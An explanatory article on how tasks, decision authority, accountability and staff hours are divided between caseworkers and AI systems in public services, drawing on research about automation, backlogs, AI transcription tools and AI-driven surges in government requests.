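# How work and decision authority are divided between staff and AI systems in public services

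## What it means for staff and AI systems to be out of balance

Public agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as who receives a benefit, how much home care a person gets and what tax a household owes. Software now does much of this work alongside staff. It checks forms, matches records, scores risks and drafts letters, and in some services it decides the outcome before any employee sees the file. *AI system* here means all such software, including programs that follow fixed rules and do not learn from data, because several of the best-documented cases involve fixed-rule programs. A *caseworker* is any public employee who handles individual cases, such as a benefits officer, social worker or care assessor.

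Work is often divided unevenly between staff and AI systems. Some staff receive more cases than they have time for, while agencies issue some AI results without checking them. Some employees also have to defend decisions they had no power to change. These problems have different remedies, and following a single claim through an agency helps to tell them apart.

### One claim, seven steps

Suppose a warehouse worker whose shifts have shrunk applies for help with the rent. The claim goes through intake, evidence gathering, assessment, decision and notice. If the claimant objects, a review inside the agency follows, and then perhaps an appeal to a tribunal outside it. Four questions apply at every step:

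- Who does the task?
- Who has decision authority, meaning the power to settle the outcome, including the power to change what a system proposes?
- Who is accountable, meaning who must justify the decision and bear the consequences if it is wrong?
- Who has the hours?

The table answers them for an invented agency of a fairly ordinary sort.

| Step | Does the task | Has authority | Is accountable | Has the hours |
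|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Web form with fixed completeness rules | Team that designs the form | Intake manager | Two phone staff, for people who get stuck |
| Evidence gathering | Record-matching software; caseworker chases gaps | Caseworker | Caseworker | Caseworker |
| Assessment | Rule-based calculator | Rules team at head office | Caseworker named on the file | Nobody |
| Decision | Caseworker accepts or rejects the calculator's figure | Caseworker, but each rejection needs a supervisor's signature | Caseworker | Caseworker, for a few minutes |
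| Notice | Language model drafts the letter | Team that owns the template | Caseworker, whom the claimant rings | Nobody: the schedule has no time for calls |
| Review | Review officer | Review officer | Review officer | Review officer, two days a week |
| Appeal | Tribunal | Tribunal | Agency, which defends its decision | Tribunal, plus one agency representative |

Evidence gathering is balanced because the caseworker who is responsible for the evidence has the authority and time to ask for more. Assessment is out of balance because the caseworker is responsible for a result that software calculates using rules controlled by a distant team. The review officer has full power over the outcome but may have too few days to use it.

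Staff and AI systems are in balance at a step when whoever is accountable for the result can change it and has time to check whether it needs changing. They are out of balance when the four things in the table don't match: task, authority, accountability and hours. An unequal split of tasks is not an imbalance in itself. A program can validate every postcode on its own without harm, as long as someone is accountable for it, can correct it and has time to look when it goes wrong.

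Imbalance takes two forms. A function is *overloaded* when more hours of work arrive than the responsible staff have. It is *unchecked* when nobody with both the power and the time to correct a result examines it. Overload is usually visible because queues grow and claimants call to ask where their money is. An unchecked function can appear to work well for years because letters go out on time, while the people who receive them bear the effects of the errors. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised welfare debts from averaged income data, is mainly an example of an unchecked function.

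A function can also be unchecked even when a staff member is involved. In Australia's home care funding system, assessors meet the older person and enter the answers but cannot change the tool's result. More hours would not help those assessors correct it, just as more formal power would do little for the review officer in the table, who works only two days a week. Overload can also leave a function unchecked, because a reviewer with three minutes for a file that needs thirty will start to approve what is on the screen.

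### How discretion left the front desk

The question of who really decides a case predates the software. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public make policy as well as carry it out, because their routines and shortcuts together determine what the agency does. He explained this by their lack of time as much as by their power. People enter these jobs with some commitment to service, but they face huge caseloads with few resources and end up processing the public in batches. These methods can be fair, but at worst they lead to favouritism and stereotyping. Lipsky saw more automation as a policy option but doubted it, writing that society was not prepared to "abandon decisions about people and discretionary intervention to machines and programmed formats".

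Two decades later, Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described Dutch agencies that had moved far in that direction. Their main case is student grants, where officials once knew many of their students, sometimes rang them to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They also awarded a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which left officers less room for judgement. By the early 1980s they could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then fixed the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the grants officers. After that, a person assessed an application only if the student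 lodged a formal objection.

Bovens and Zouridis call the starting point a *street-level* bureaucracy. In a *screen-level* bureaucracy, staff still handle individual cases but work through templates and decision trees. In a *system-level* bureaucracy, they handle individual cases only when someone complains. Dutch speeding fines had nearly reached the system level. A camera recorded the number plate, a central agency's computer issued the fine, and nobody looked at the circumstances until a public prosecutor did so on appeal.

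Discretion moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who choose how to define a vague term or link one agency's records to another's. For example, the designers of the student finance system coded one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, which an administrative court rejected. A misreading in the code affects every student it applies to, while a grants officer who misread the rule would have got only some files wrong.

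Bovens and Zouridis also saw benefits in this change. The expert system, they write, does not look out of the window to see whether the applicant came by car, and they cite research in which such systems improved the legal quality of decisions. They limit their claim to large agencies that handle thousands of cases under if-then rules, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing could change in the same way. The detail most relevant to the four questions is from the early 1980s, when grants officers were formally responsible for assessing applications but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's answer. They remained accountable for decisions after the authority to make them had moved to the computer.

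### Which part of the decision, and how far

Automation can apply to one part of a decision and not the next. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a framework for choosing which functions to automate and to what extent. It has four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and decision implementation. Its ten levels of automation range from a computer that offers no help to one that makes all the decisions without human input. They argued that the choice needs care because automation replaces some human work and changes the work that remains.

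The stages fit the rent claim well enough. Intake and evidence gathering are acquisition, assessment is analysis, the decision is selection, and the notice and payment are implementation. In a review or appeal, the same file goes through the stages again.

*Algorithms in the court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2023) describes low, intermediate, high and full automation at each stage of judges' work, and these levels apply easily to caseworkers too. With low automation of implementation, the computer acts only after a person approves. At the intermediate level, the person has a limited time to veto. At the high level, the computer acts by itself, tells the person only if the context requires it, and allows an override afterwards. An agency could describe any of these as keeping a human involved, but they require very different amounts of staff time. Approval takes staff time on every case. Because a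 veto takes almost none, it may protect nobody if staff are busy when the time to veto begins.

A subtler problem arises when some stages of a decision are more automated than others. If information acquisition is highly automated, the computer gathers, filters and ranks the information before anyone sees it. A caseworker can then have sole authority over the final choice and still be choosing from facts that software selected. Asking only whether a human makes the final decision misses this, so the role of the human has to be assessed separately at each stage.

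Members of the public also seem to draw some of these distinctions. Barysė and Sarel surveyed 296 people in Lithuania about automation in courts. On the whole, respondents expected the fairest outcomes when information gathering had an intermediate level of automation and later stages had lower levels. Those with a legal profession were more wary than others of automated implementation. The survey measured beliefs about fairness, so it cannot show which arrangement produces better decisions. The framework is also incomplete, because a level of automation describes how a person and a machine share a function but not who is accountable for the outcome or how much time that person has.

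### Three kinds of system

A caseworker's chance of catching an error also depends on how the software works. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. Three broader categories are enough for most questions about the division of work.

In a *rule-based* system, people write the decision rules. The benefit eligibility platforms of Florida, Texas and California are rule-based, and their failures typically came from wrongly coded rules. An expert can in principle trace such an error, although this can be impractical when thousands of rules interact. Simple rules can also discriminate. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may deny them to women on maternity leave.

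A *trained* system derives its rules from past cases. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one to score the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, so auditors can read the weight of each factor. Even experts struggle to inspect other trained systems, such as deep neural networks, and have to test them by watching how the outputs change with the inputs.

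A *language-model* system generates text after being trained on a broad range of general material, usually by an outside company. An agency can adopt one without specialist engineers, and may be tempted to trust the supplier's general tests. New York City's chatbot for business owners wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues call a language model that can also use tools and carry out a series of steps an agentic system. Somebody has to monitor both the process while it runs and the result.

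What a check requires depends on the type of system. A caseworker using a rule-based calculator may know exactly which rule is wrong but be unable to change it. If the system is an opaque trained model, the caseworker may have full authority to override it without being able to tell when they should. A language model can give a fluent reason for its output that doesn't reflect how it produced that output, so the reviewer's job seems easier but is actually harder.

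Researchers often conflate different kinds of AI system. Rystrøm and colleagues found that, of 91 highly cited papers on AI in government, 31% motivated their work with one kind of system but studied another, and 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied supported. A finding about a fixed-rule calculator may still hold for a language model, but researchers need to argue why it would.

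### Answering for what the system decided

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) name the situation the Dutch grants officers were in. They interviewed 16 workers in the United States: six doctors, five bank staff, and five people they classed as management, ranging from crew members at a chain to a director of recruitment. All had used their system for at least three months, and each showed the interviewer how it worked on the job. The researchers identified three roles for the software by comparing who issued the consequential decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences when it went wrong.

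An AI system used as an *assistant* supports a worker who makes the decision and is accountable for it. The doctors, who were in this position, wanted to know when a system was likely to be unreliable, and experts wanted shorter explanations than trainees did.

When software acts as an *arbiter*, it makes the decision and the worker has to explain it. Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position the "explainer-of-record". Automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and bank staff told applicants the result. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer had seen two friends in very similar circumstances get opposite decisions and could offer little beyond an apology. Others knew of bankruptcies that followed medical events or natural disasters, but had few ways to get those facts into the decision.

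As a *manager*, the software sets the default for other people's work, for instance through shift schedules or hiring recommendations. Staff have little to explain unless they depart from that default. This role is easy to confuse with the assistant role because the screens can look identical. Lee and colleagues classed a recommending system as a manager when the organisation expected staff to follow it and wanted reasons from those who did not. By that test, the caseworker in the table, who needs a signature for every rejection, has something closer to a manager than an assistant, even if the job description describes an assistant.

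The general pattern is *accountability-authority asymmetry*, in which workers answer for outcomes that the AI system decides. It was most visible among the bank staff.

The sample came from healthcare, finance and management, so applying the result to government is an inference. Each role also coincides almost entirely with one line of work, so the interviews cannot separate the effect of being an arbiter's spokesman from the effect of working in a bank. Lee and colleagues also did not interview customers, system designers or the executives who chose the systems. The inference still looks reasonable because Bovens and Zouridis had already found officials in a very similar position. Explaining a refusal may matter even more in a benefits office because users of public services, as Lipsky observed, can rarely choose who serves them, while a rejected borrower can try another lender.

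The bank staff faced an awkward conversation, but the consequences for a worker can be much worse when a whole system fails in public. Elish (2019) named *Moral Crumple Zones* after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for events over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

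One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made matters much worse. Plant managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error.

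Elish accepts that the operators made real mistakes, but she argues that they were blamed out of proportion to their control, while the designers of the control room and the managers who cut corners on maintenance received little attention. Her evidence is accident histories and press coverage, mostly from nuclear power and aviation, which show that the pattern occurs but not how often. The gap between control and responsibility can be just as wide in a benefits agency, although its errors reach people in thousands of separate letters and there may never be a single crash to investigate.

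### An office in numbers

Authority and accountability are hard to quantify, but staff hours are easier. For example, a hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week and employs 25 caseworkers. After meetings, training and other duties, each caseworker has 30 hours a week for cases.

| | Claims a week | Minutes each | Hours a week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine claims | 700 | 15 | 175 |
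| Complex claims | 300 | 85 | 425 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 36 on average | 600 |

The 25 caseworkers each have 30 hours a week, or 750 hours in total. *Utilisation* is the hours of work arriving divided by the staff hours available, which here is 600 / 750, or 80%. The remaining 150 hours, which are six per caseworker or nine minutes per claim, have to cover busy weeks, absences and any second look at a doubtful file.

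Routine claims make up 70% of the claims received but only 29% of the hours worked, so a manager will conclude that the office does mostly routine work if they count claims, but not if they count hours. Almost no claim takes close to the average of 36 minutes.

At first, no AI system makes decisions in the office. Caseworkers assess each claim, can change the result, are accountable for it, and on average have enough time to do this work properly. The office is therefore in balance under the four-part definition.

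## What is left for staff when routine work is automated

The benefits office with 25 caseworkers now buys rule-based software to settle its 700 routine claims. Nearly all managers would start with these claims because they follow clear rules and arrive in bulk. The usual way to divide work is *leftover allocation*, which gives software whatever it can do and leaves the rest to people.

Straub, Hashem and colleagues, in *AI for bureaucratic productivity*, applied similar reasoning to the whole of UK central government. They estimated that the government handles about a billion transactions with the public each year, of which about 143 million are complex but repetitive. They rated services with a larger share of routine tasks as more automatable, and by that measure 84% of the complex transactions were highly automatable. The estimate covers the work that software might take over and gives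 much less information about the jobs that would remain.

### A list from air traffic control

The best-known attempt to divide work between people and machines came from aviation. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a plan for research on American air traffic control, Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951) listed what people do better and what machines do better. This became known as the Fitts list.

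| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying force precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and working flexibly | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing a lot for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
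| Judgement | |

Fitts and colleagues admitted that some of the statements in their list were little better than informed opinion, and that nobody could foresee what machines people would build. Several entries are now out of date. De Winter and Dodou (2011) pointed out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that computers could by then beat people at recognising faces in some conditions, and that machine learning had given them a form of inductive reasoning. An office that divides work using the list has to revise the division whenever software improves, and the work left for staff changes each time.

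Dekker and Woods (2002) raised a more basic objection to such lists in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that the lists wrongly assume a machine can take over a task without changing the work around it. Automation "transforms human practice" and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. When software takes over routine claims in the benefits office, the rest of a caseworker's job changes too, because they also get the claims the software couldn't settle and calls from people who don't understand its letters.

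De Winter and Dodou defend Fitts's list as a simple theory of which functions engineers automate. They don't think it was meant as a method for designing jobs. They also show that much of the later criticism was already in the 1951 report, including a warning that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose some of their skill in manual control. But in 1962 Fitts himself called his attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

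The defence seems right but limited. The list is a fairly good guide to what an agency will automate, but it doesn't indicate how many caseworkers the agency will still need or what they will have to know.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) examined the tasks left to operators in automated industrial control rooms. Designers often regarded the operator as unreliable and tried to remove them. Ironically, the operator kept whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. This could be "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and designers might give little thought to supporting the person who had to do them.

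### Seventy per cent of claims, 29% of hours

For the benefits office, the remainder is 300 complex claims a week. The software has saved only 175 of the 600 hours of work. If routine cases make up a share *p* of all cases and take *r* minutes each, and the others take *c* minutes, then automating the routine ones removes this share of the hours:

*p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *c*)

Suppose 70% of claims are routine and take staff 15 minutes each, while the other 30% take 85 minutes each. Automating the routine claims would save 10.5 of the 36 minutes staff spend on the average claim, or 29% of their time. The average claim left for staff would take 85 minutes, up from 36, although no individual claim would have become harder.

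A manager who counts claims sees a fall of 70%, so cutting the staff by 40%, from 25 to 15, may look cautious.

| | Before | Software, 25 staff | Software, 15 staff | Software, 18 staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims for staff each week | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Hours of work | 600 | 425 | 425 | 425 |
| Hours available | 750 | 750 | 450 | 540 |
| Utilisation | 80% | 57% | 94% | 79% |
| Complex claims per caseworker | 12 | 12 | 20 | About 17 |

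The cut removes 300 staff hours, but the software saved only 175. The other 125 come out of the office's reserve, which shrinks from 150 hours to 25. If complex claims take 90 minutes instead of 85, the reserve is gone, and waiting times grow sharply well before it runs out. The office needs 18 caseworkers to return to roughly its old utilisation.

These figures also assume that the software creates no new work for staff. If the office with 15 staff spent just over two minutes checking each of the software's 700 weekly decisions, it would use up all 25 spare hours and have no reserve.

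Eichler (2026), in *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe*, reported that an AI tool could help replace the jobs that the English county was cutting. Whether that is safe depends on how many hours of that work the tool can do. The 84% figure from Straub and colleagues doesn't resolve the same question for central government, because it is a share of transactions, not of staff time. They also calculate that saving a minute on every complex transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work a year, but they use the minute as an illustration and did not measure it.

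### Losing practice along with the easy cases

Bainbridge argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. This is a reason to doubt the assumption behind the arithmetic, that an hour of a caseworker's time is as good after automation as before.

Skills fade without use. An experienced operator could move a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshot and had to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator might perform like the inexperienced one. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it, and they build it by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation could not be expected to have.

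Operators also need to understand what the plant is currently doing. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who steps in only when the automation fails has to act before they have that understanding, usually when conditions are already abnormal.

Bainbridge's evidence came from process plants and flight decks, so applying it to casework is an argument by analogy, and some parts carry over better than others. A benefits officer does not operate equipment by hand and usually has more than a few seconds to respond. But new officers plausibly learn what an ordinary claim looks like by handling ordinary claims, and they need that knowledge to recognise an odd one. The Dutch grants officers who once knew many of their students also understood cases in a way that no one can by first opening the file after an objection.

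A welfare reform in Indiana shows what can happen when an office loses experienced staff. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, retells the case from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. Career caseworkers used to interview applicants for health coverage and food assistance in person. The state replaced those interviews with online forms, a phone line and newly hired call-centre staff, who were too inexperienced to evaluate the complex calls they received and also had millions of pages of documents to index. Denials rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. Indiana changed its software, staff and way of meeting applicants at the same time, so the case cannot show how much harm the automation alone caused.

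Bainbridge's remedy was practice, either on a simulator or through a short period of manual control in every shift. She added that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. The benefits office could provide similar practice by sending 70 of the 700 routine claims to caseworkers. This would take 17.5 hours a week. An office with 25 staff could easily spare that time, but with 15 it would use most of the reserve.

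### From writing to checking

Many newer tools leave every case with staff but take over the writing. An AI transcription tool records and transcribes a conversation between a social worker and a client, then uses a language model to draft the case note, assessment or care plan. The social worker has to check the record instead of writing it. One such tool was in use at 85 local authorities in early 2025, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*.

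The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers and managers about AI transcription tools across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation. Almost all the social workers reported meaningful benefits, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. They spent less time on administration, and some had better relationships with clients and a better work-life balance. But Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) reports the study's warning of a "great risk" that inaccurate information would enter care records. Social workers were fully accountable for using the tools even though they lacked training and guidance.

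These social workers are better placed than the bank staff who had to explain loan decisions they couldn't change, because they can correct the draft and attended the meeting it describes. Whether their work is in balance depends mostly on having enough time to read the draft properly while they still remember the conversation clearly.

A missed error matters because other people use the notes. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) held a workshop with about 35 Danish caseworkers and interviewed five who specialised in job placement. They found that caseworkers used documentation to work together as well as to keep a record. Before a meeting, a caseworker pieces together colleagues' memos, medical descriptions and papers from a union, and depends on how well other people wrote them. A colleague who reads a wrong sentence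 six months later has little chance of spotting the error because they were not at the meeting.

Drafts can also shift work to the reader. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarised a study in which clinicians using these tools had modestly lower median documentation times but produced longer notes. If colleagues have to read those notes in full, the extra reading time offsets part of the saving. Bainbridge had already cited a 1980 experiment by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

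### A language model reads child welfare notes

How much checking a tool needs depends on where it goes wrong. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency, which worried that some families stayed involved with it for longer than necessary. Each family usually has a service plan listing activities, such as a parent learning to control their anger, and caseworkers write notes on every visit, call and email. The researchers tested whether a language model could pick out the notes that showed work on the plan.

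For this test, the researchers used 100 of the 720 closed cases they had records for, 25 from each of four duration bands. They chose Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, because it could run on a local machine without sending sensitive files elsewhere. They prompted the model to summarise each note and then answer yes or no on whether it indicated progress on a given activity. One researcher labelled about 6,000 notes by hand and took the ambiguous ones to colleagues at the agency.

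| Length of case | Notes | Agreement | Kappa | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5–145 days | 530 | 80% | 0.604 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 925 | 78% | 0.550 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 1,485 | 73% | 0.402 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 3,095 | 73% | 0.470 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the shortest cases, the model and the researcher agreed on 80% of notes, compared with about 50% expected by chance. In cases lasting 233 to 387 days, the model produced false positives for nearly half of the irrelevant notes, marking them as relevant to the plan when the researcher did not.

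The two longer bands contain about three-quarters of the notes, so the model was least reliable where staff have the most to read. As in the benefits office, a few difficult cases account for most of the work.

Some errors came from the set-up. The researchers had removed names to protect families, which made it harder for the model to identify who had done what. The model also missed the meaning of a hospital's acronym and "Form 1", a mental health term. A stronger model with a glossary would probably do better on these, and much stronger models now exist.

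Other errors are harder to fix. Long cases drift from their plans as new problems arise. A parent who was supposed to work on communicating with a child may be put under house arrest and unable to visit, so the notes turn to something else. In another case, the plan said the agency would get separated parents to work with a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them instead. Agency staff said managers might consider this irrelevant to the plan, but it could count because caseworkers often do such things outside their formal duties to build rapport. A better model cannot settle whether such work counts, because the agency's own staff may disagree about it.

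Moon and colleagues found that tracking themes across the notes showed how the longest cases moved away from their plans. Agency staff suggested that future tools might use such signals to prompt a caseworker to revisit the goals. The study covers one agency and one main model, and it tested the labels on closed cases, so it cannot show whether caseworkers would save any time.

### Who counted the hours saved

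Governments and suppliers publish totals for time saved, and some are large. The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* is a case study of Justice Transcribe, an AI transcription tool for probation officers in England and Wales. *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time*, in Scottish Legal News, reports that the tool could save an estimated 450,000 staff hours a year. That equals the case time of about 290 people, at 30 hours of casework a week each. *How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually* (Potter, 2026) gives the figure in its title for Lancashire County Council's use of Microsoft AI in social care.

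An estimate of what a tool could save is only as good as the saving per task it is based on. The benefits that social workers described to the Ada Lovelace Institute are self-reported, while the study that Wong summarised compared documentation times and found a modest reduction. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* reports that the Institute has separately criticised AI productivity research for relying on self-reported surveys, and has noted that estimates vary widely and that positive findings often get more attention than null ones. Self-reports can also be negative, as in a survey cited by the Roosevelt Institute in which more than 75% of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way.

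Correcting drafts can take up much of the time that a drafting tool saves. Suppose a social worker takes 30 minutes to write a note by hand. With the tool, they spend 12 minutes reading and correcting each draft, and one draft in ten is so poor that they write the note again from scratch. Rewriting adds an average of 3 minutes per note, so the average saving is 30 − 12 − 3, or 15 minutes. A social worker who approves every draft unread would appear to save the full 30 minutes.

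Councils risk misjudging these tools. Government Transformation reports that most of their evaluations focus on measures such as time saved on paperwork or the number of cases handled. A tool does better on those measures when staff check its output less carefully. A fair trial would time the whole process up to a corrected record, then compare a sample of records with the recordings. It would also count the time colleagues later spend reading the notes and repairing errors. A single annual total does not show these results separately.

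### More time for clients, or fewer staff

There is still a good case for removing paperwork, which is that it could give staff more time with people. The UK Department of Health and Social Care gives this reason in the title of its *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?* for the Ada Lovelace Institute, also thinks transcription tools could let social workers spend considerably more time with people, but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly. The interviews give some support for the benefit, because social workers described better relationships with clients as well as faster notes.

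In the benefits office, the 175 hours saved come to 35 minutes for each complex claim. If the office keeps all 25 caseworkers, it can spend two hours on a complex claim instead of 85 minutes and still have the same reserve as before. If it cuts ten jobs, it has no extra time for claimants. An agency that promises more time with clients without also promising to keep enough staff will therefore probably break its promise.

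It is less clear whether staff find a caseload of only difficult cases rewarding or exhausting. Bainbridge cited a preliminary study of industrial control system operators by Ekkers and colleagues. Operators tended to report less stress and better health if their processes were complex, and also if their processes were easy to control. A varied job and a controllable process were associated with a stronger feeling of achievement. These are correlations from industrial plants, but they suggest that difficult work does not necessarily exhaust people.

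In Indiana, staff burned out correcting mistakes from a system that other people had designed. The British social workers who reported a better work-life balance had less paperwork but still handled their easier cases. An agency would need a comparison of the same caseworkers before and after their routine cases were automated, which neither account provides.

The Danish caseworkers in the workshop by Flügge and colleagues saw value in AI when it could strengthen their argument to managers that a case needed extra resources, or support their choice of a job placement programme for an unemployed person. Leftover allocation doesn't provide either kind of help with hard cases.

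## How backlogs form and move to other offices

After the cut to 15 caseworkers, claimants would wait much longer than before, even though the benefits office would still have 25 spare hours in an average week. The waits would grow because claims arrive unevenly and vary in how long they take.

### Why waits grow before the hours run out

A caseworker cannot save spare hours from a quiet Tuesday for a busy Thursday. Work that piles up on Thursday has to wait for the next spare hour, which comes fairly soon when utilisation is 80% but not when it is 94%.

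Queueing theory has a simple formula for one person working through one list, if claims arrive at random and handling times vary widely (strictly, if they follow an exponential distribution). With utilisation *u*, the average wait before anyone starts on a claim, in multiples of the average handling time, is:

*u* / (1 − *u*)

The bottom of the fraction is the spare capacity, so the wait grows without limit as that shrinks to nothing.

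| Utilisation | Wait, in multiples of handling time |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 94.4% (office with 15 staff) | 17 |
| 98% | 49 |

In the benefits office, the average claim that reaches staff now takes 85 minutes to handle, up from 36. If each caseworker has a separate list, the average wait rises from 4 times the average handling time to 17 times. That increases the wait from 2.4 working hours (under half a day) to 24 (four days).

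Waits are much shorter if all 15 caseworkers draw from one shared list, because a claim then waits only when everybody is busy. The multi-server version of the formula gives an average wait of about 80 minutes with 15 caseworkers and about six minutes with 18. Even with a shared list, then, losing three caseworkers makes the average wait about 14 times as long.

The mathematician John Kingman published a correction in 1961 for arrivals and handling times that vary more or less than the simple formula assumes. For a single list, the multiple becomes approximately:

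*u* / (1 − *u*) × (*a*² + *s*²) / 2

Here *s* is the standard deviation of handling times divided by their average, and *a* is the same ratio for the gaps between arrivals. When both equal 1, the correction has no effect.

Suppose arrivals are random, so *a* is 1, and the average claim takes 85 minutes. If every claim took exactly 85 minutes, *s* would be 0 and the multiple would fall from 17 to 8.5. If nine claims in ten took 50 minutes and the tenth took 400, the average would still be 85 minutes, but *s* would be about 1.24 and the multiple about 21. An office that keeps only the difficult cases may well have a few very long ones, and a staffing plan based on the average will miss their effect. Bursts of claims, for instance after a landlord raises hundreds of rents on the same day, increase *a* and so also raise the multiple.

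### When more work arrives than staff can do

These formulas only work when the workload is below 100% of capacity. If complex claims rise by 10%, from 300 to 330 a week, the office needs 467.5 hours a week to process all its claims but has only 450. It falls 17.5 hours behind each week, so the backlog grows by about 12 claims a week as long as the extra claims keep coming.

After a year, about 640 claims would be waiting, which is two weeks' work for the whole office. Even if claims then dropped back to 300 a week, clearing the backlog would take another 36 weeks, because the office would have only its original 25 spare hours a week to work on it.

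A backlog also creates work because waiting claimants ring to ask what is happening. If one in ten claimants rings each week and each call takes a caseworker ten minutes, 640 waiting claims add almost 11 hours of work a week, and the weekly shortfall grows from 17.5 hours to about 28.

### Requests written with a chatbot

A 10% rise in claims could come from a recession, a change in the rules, or claimants using AI. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define *agentic flooding* as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. Their "agents" include ordinary consumer chatbots, which typically come with tools such as web search.

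The proposed explanation is that many people apply only if the likely benefit is worth the effort, and a chatbot can reduce that effort by explaining the rules, drafting the letter and keeping track of deadlines. Easier access increased demand before chatbots too. Schmitz and colleagues cite a Boston app for requesting municipal services that led to 33% more reports. Some of the extra applicants will have been entitled all along. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so even a surge of valid claims could strain it.

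*Quantitative* flooding means more requests, and *qualitative* flooding means more complex ones. In the benefits office, 300 claims that each take 10% longer also come to 467.5 hours. A manager who counts only the number of claims would see no change while the backlog grew.

Schmitz and colleagues used a language model to search for real cases in 13 areas of government in 12 countries. The search produced 2,288 candidate services. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, there was evidence that demand had changed, and an official or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. A person checked every case before it entered the dataset. This left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. Government officials attributed the change to AI in 58 of them. In the other 26, only outside sources did, such as news outlets or legal publications.

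Fifty of the cases were coded as quantitative and 76 as qualitative, with 42 counted as both. In 87% of cases, the mechanism was a language model producing text with little effort. In almost all cases, people still handled the rest of the process.

The German social courts hear disputes over benefits and have to process every claim people file. Some of these courts attribute a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 largely to AI-generated claims, and some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Refused claimants now contest decisions more often when a lot of money is at stake, though there is no evidence that their chances have improved. Schmitz and colleagues expect flooding to be worst in services like this, where success is worth money and the effort of writing a claim used to limit demand.

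Australia's federal government considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated submissions. Opposition politicians attacked its changes as undemocratic. Because the government was using the claim about AI to argue for a contested policy, there is reason to want request counts and samples of the requests before accepting the claim.

In Brazil, some people tried to get temporary disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. This is fraud, and it calls for a different response than a valid, well-written claim does.

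Schmitz and colleagues say their data cannot show that AI caused any of these surges, or how common flooding is. They collected only cases of flooding, so they cannot compare them with similar services where people also used chatbots but demand stayed flat. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of the plotted series start rising before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Policy changes and the economy also affect demand.

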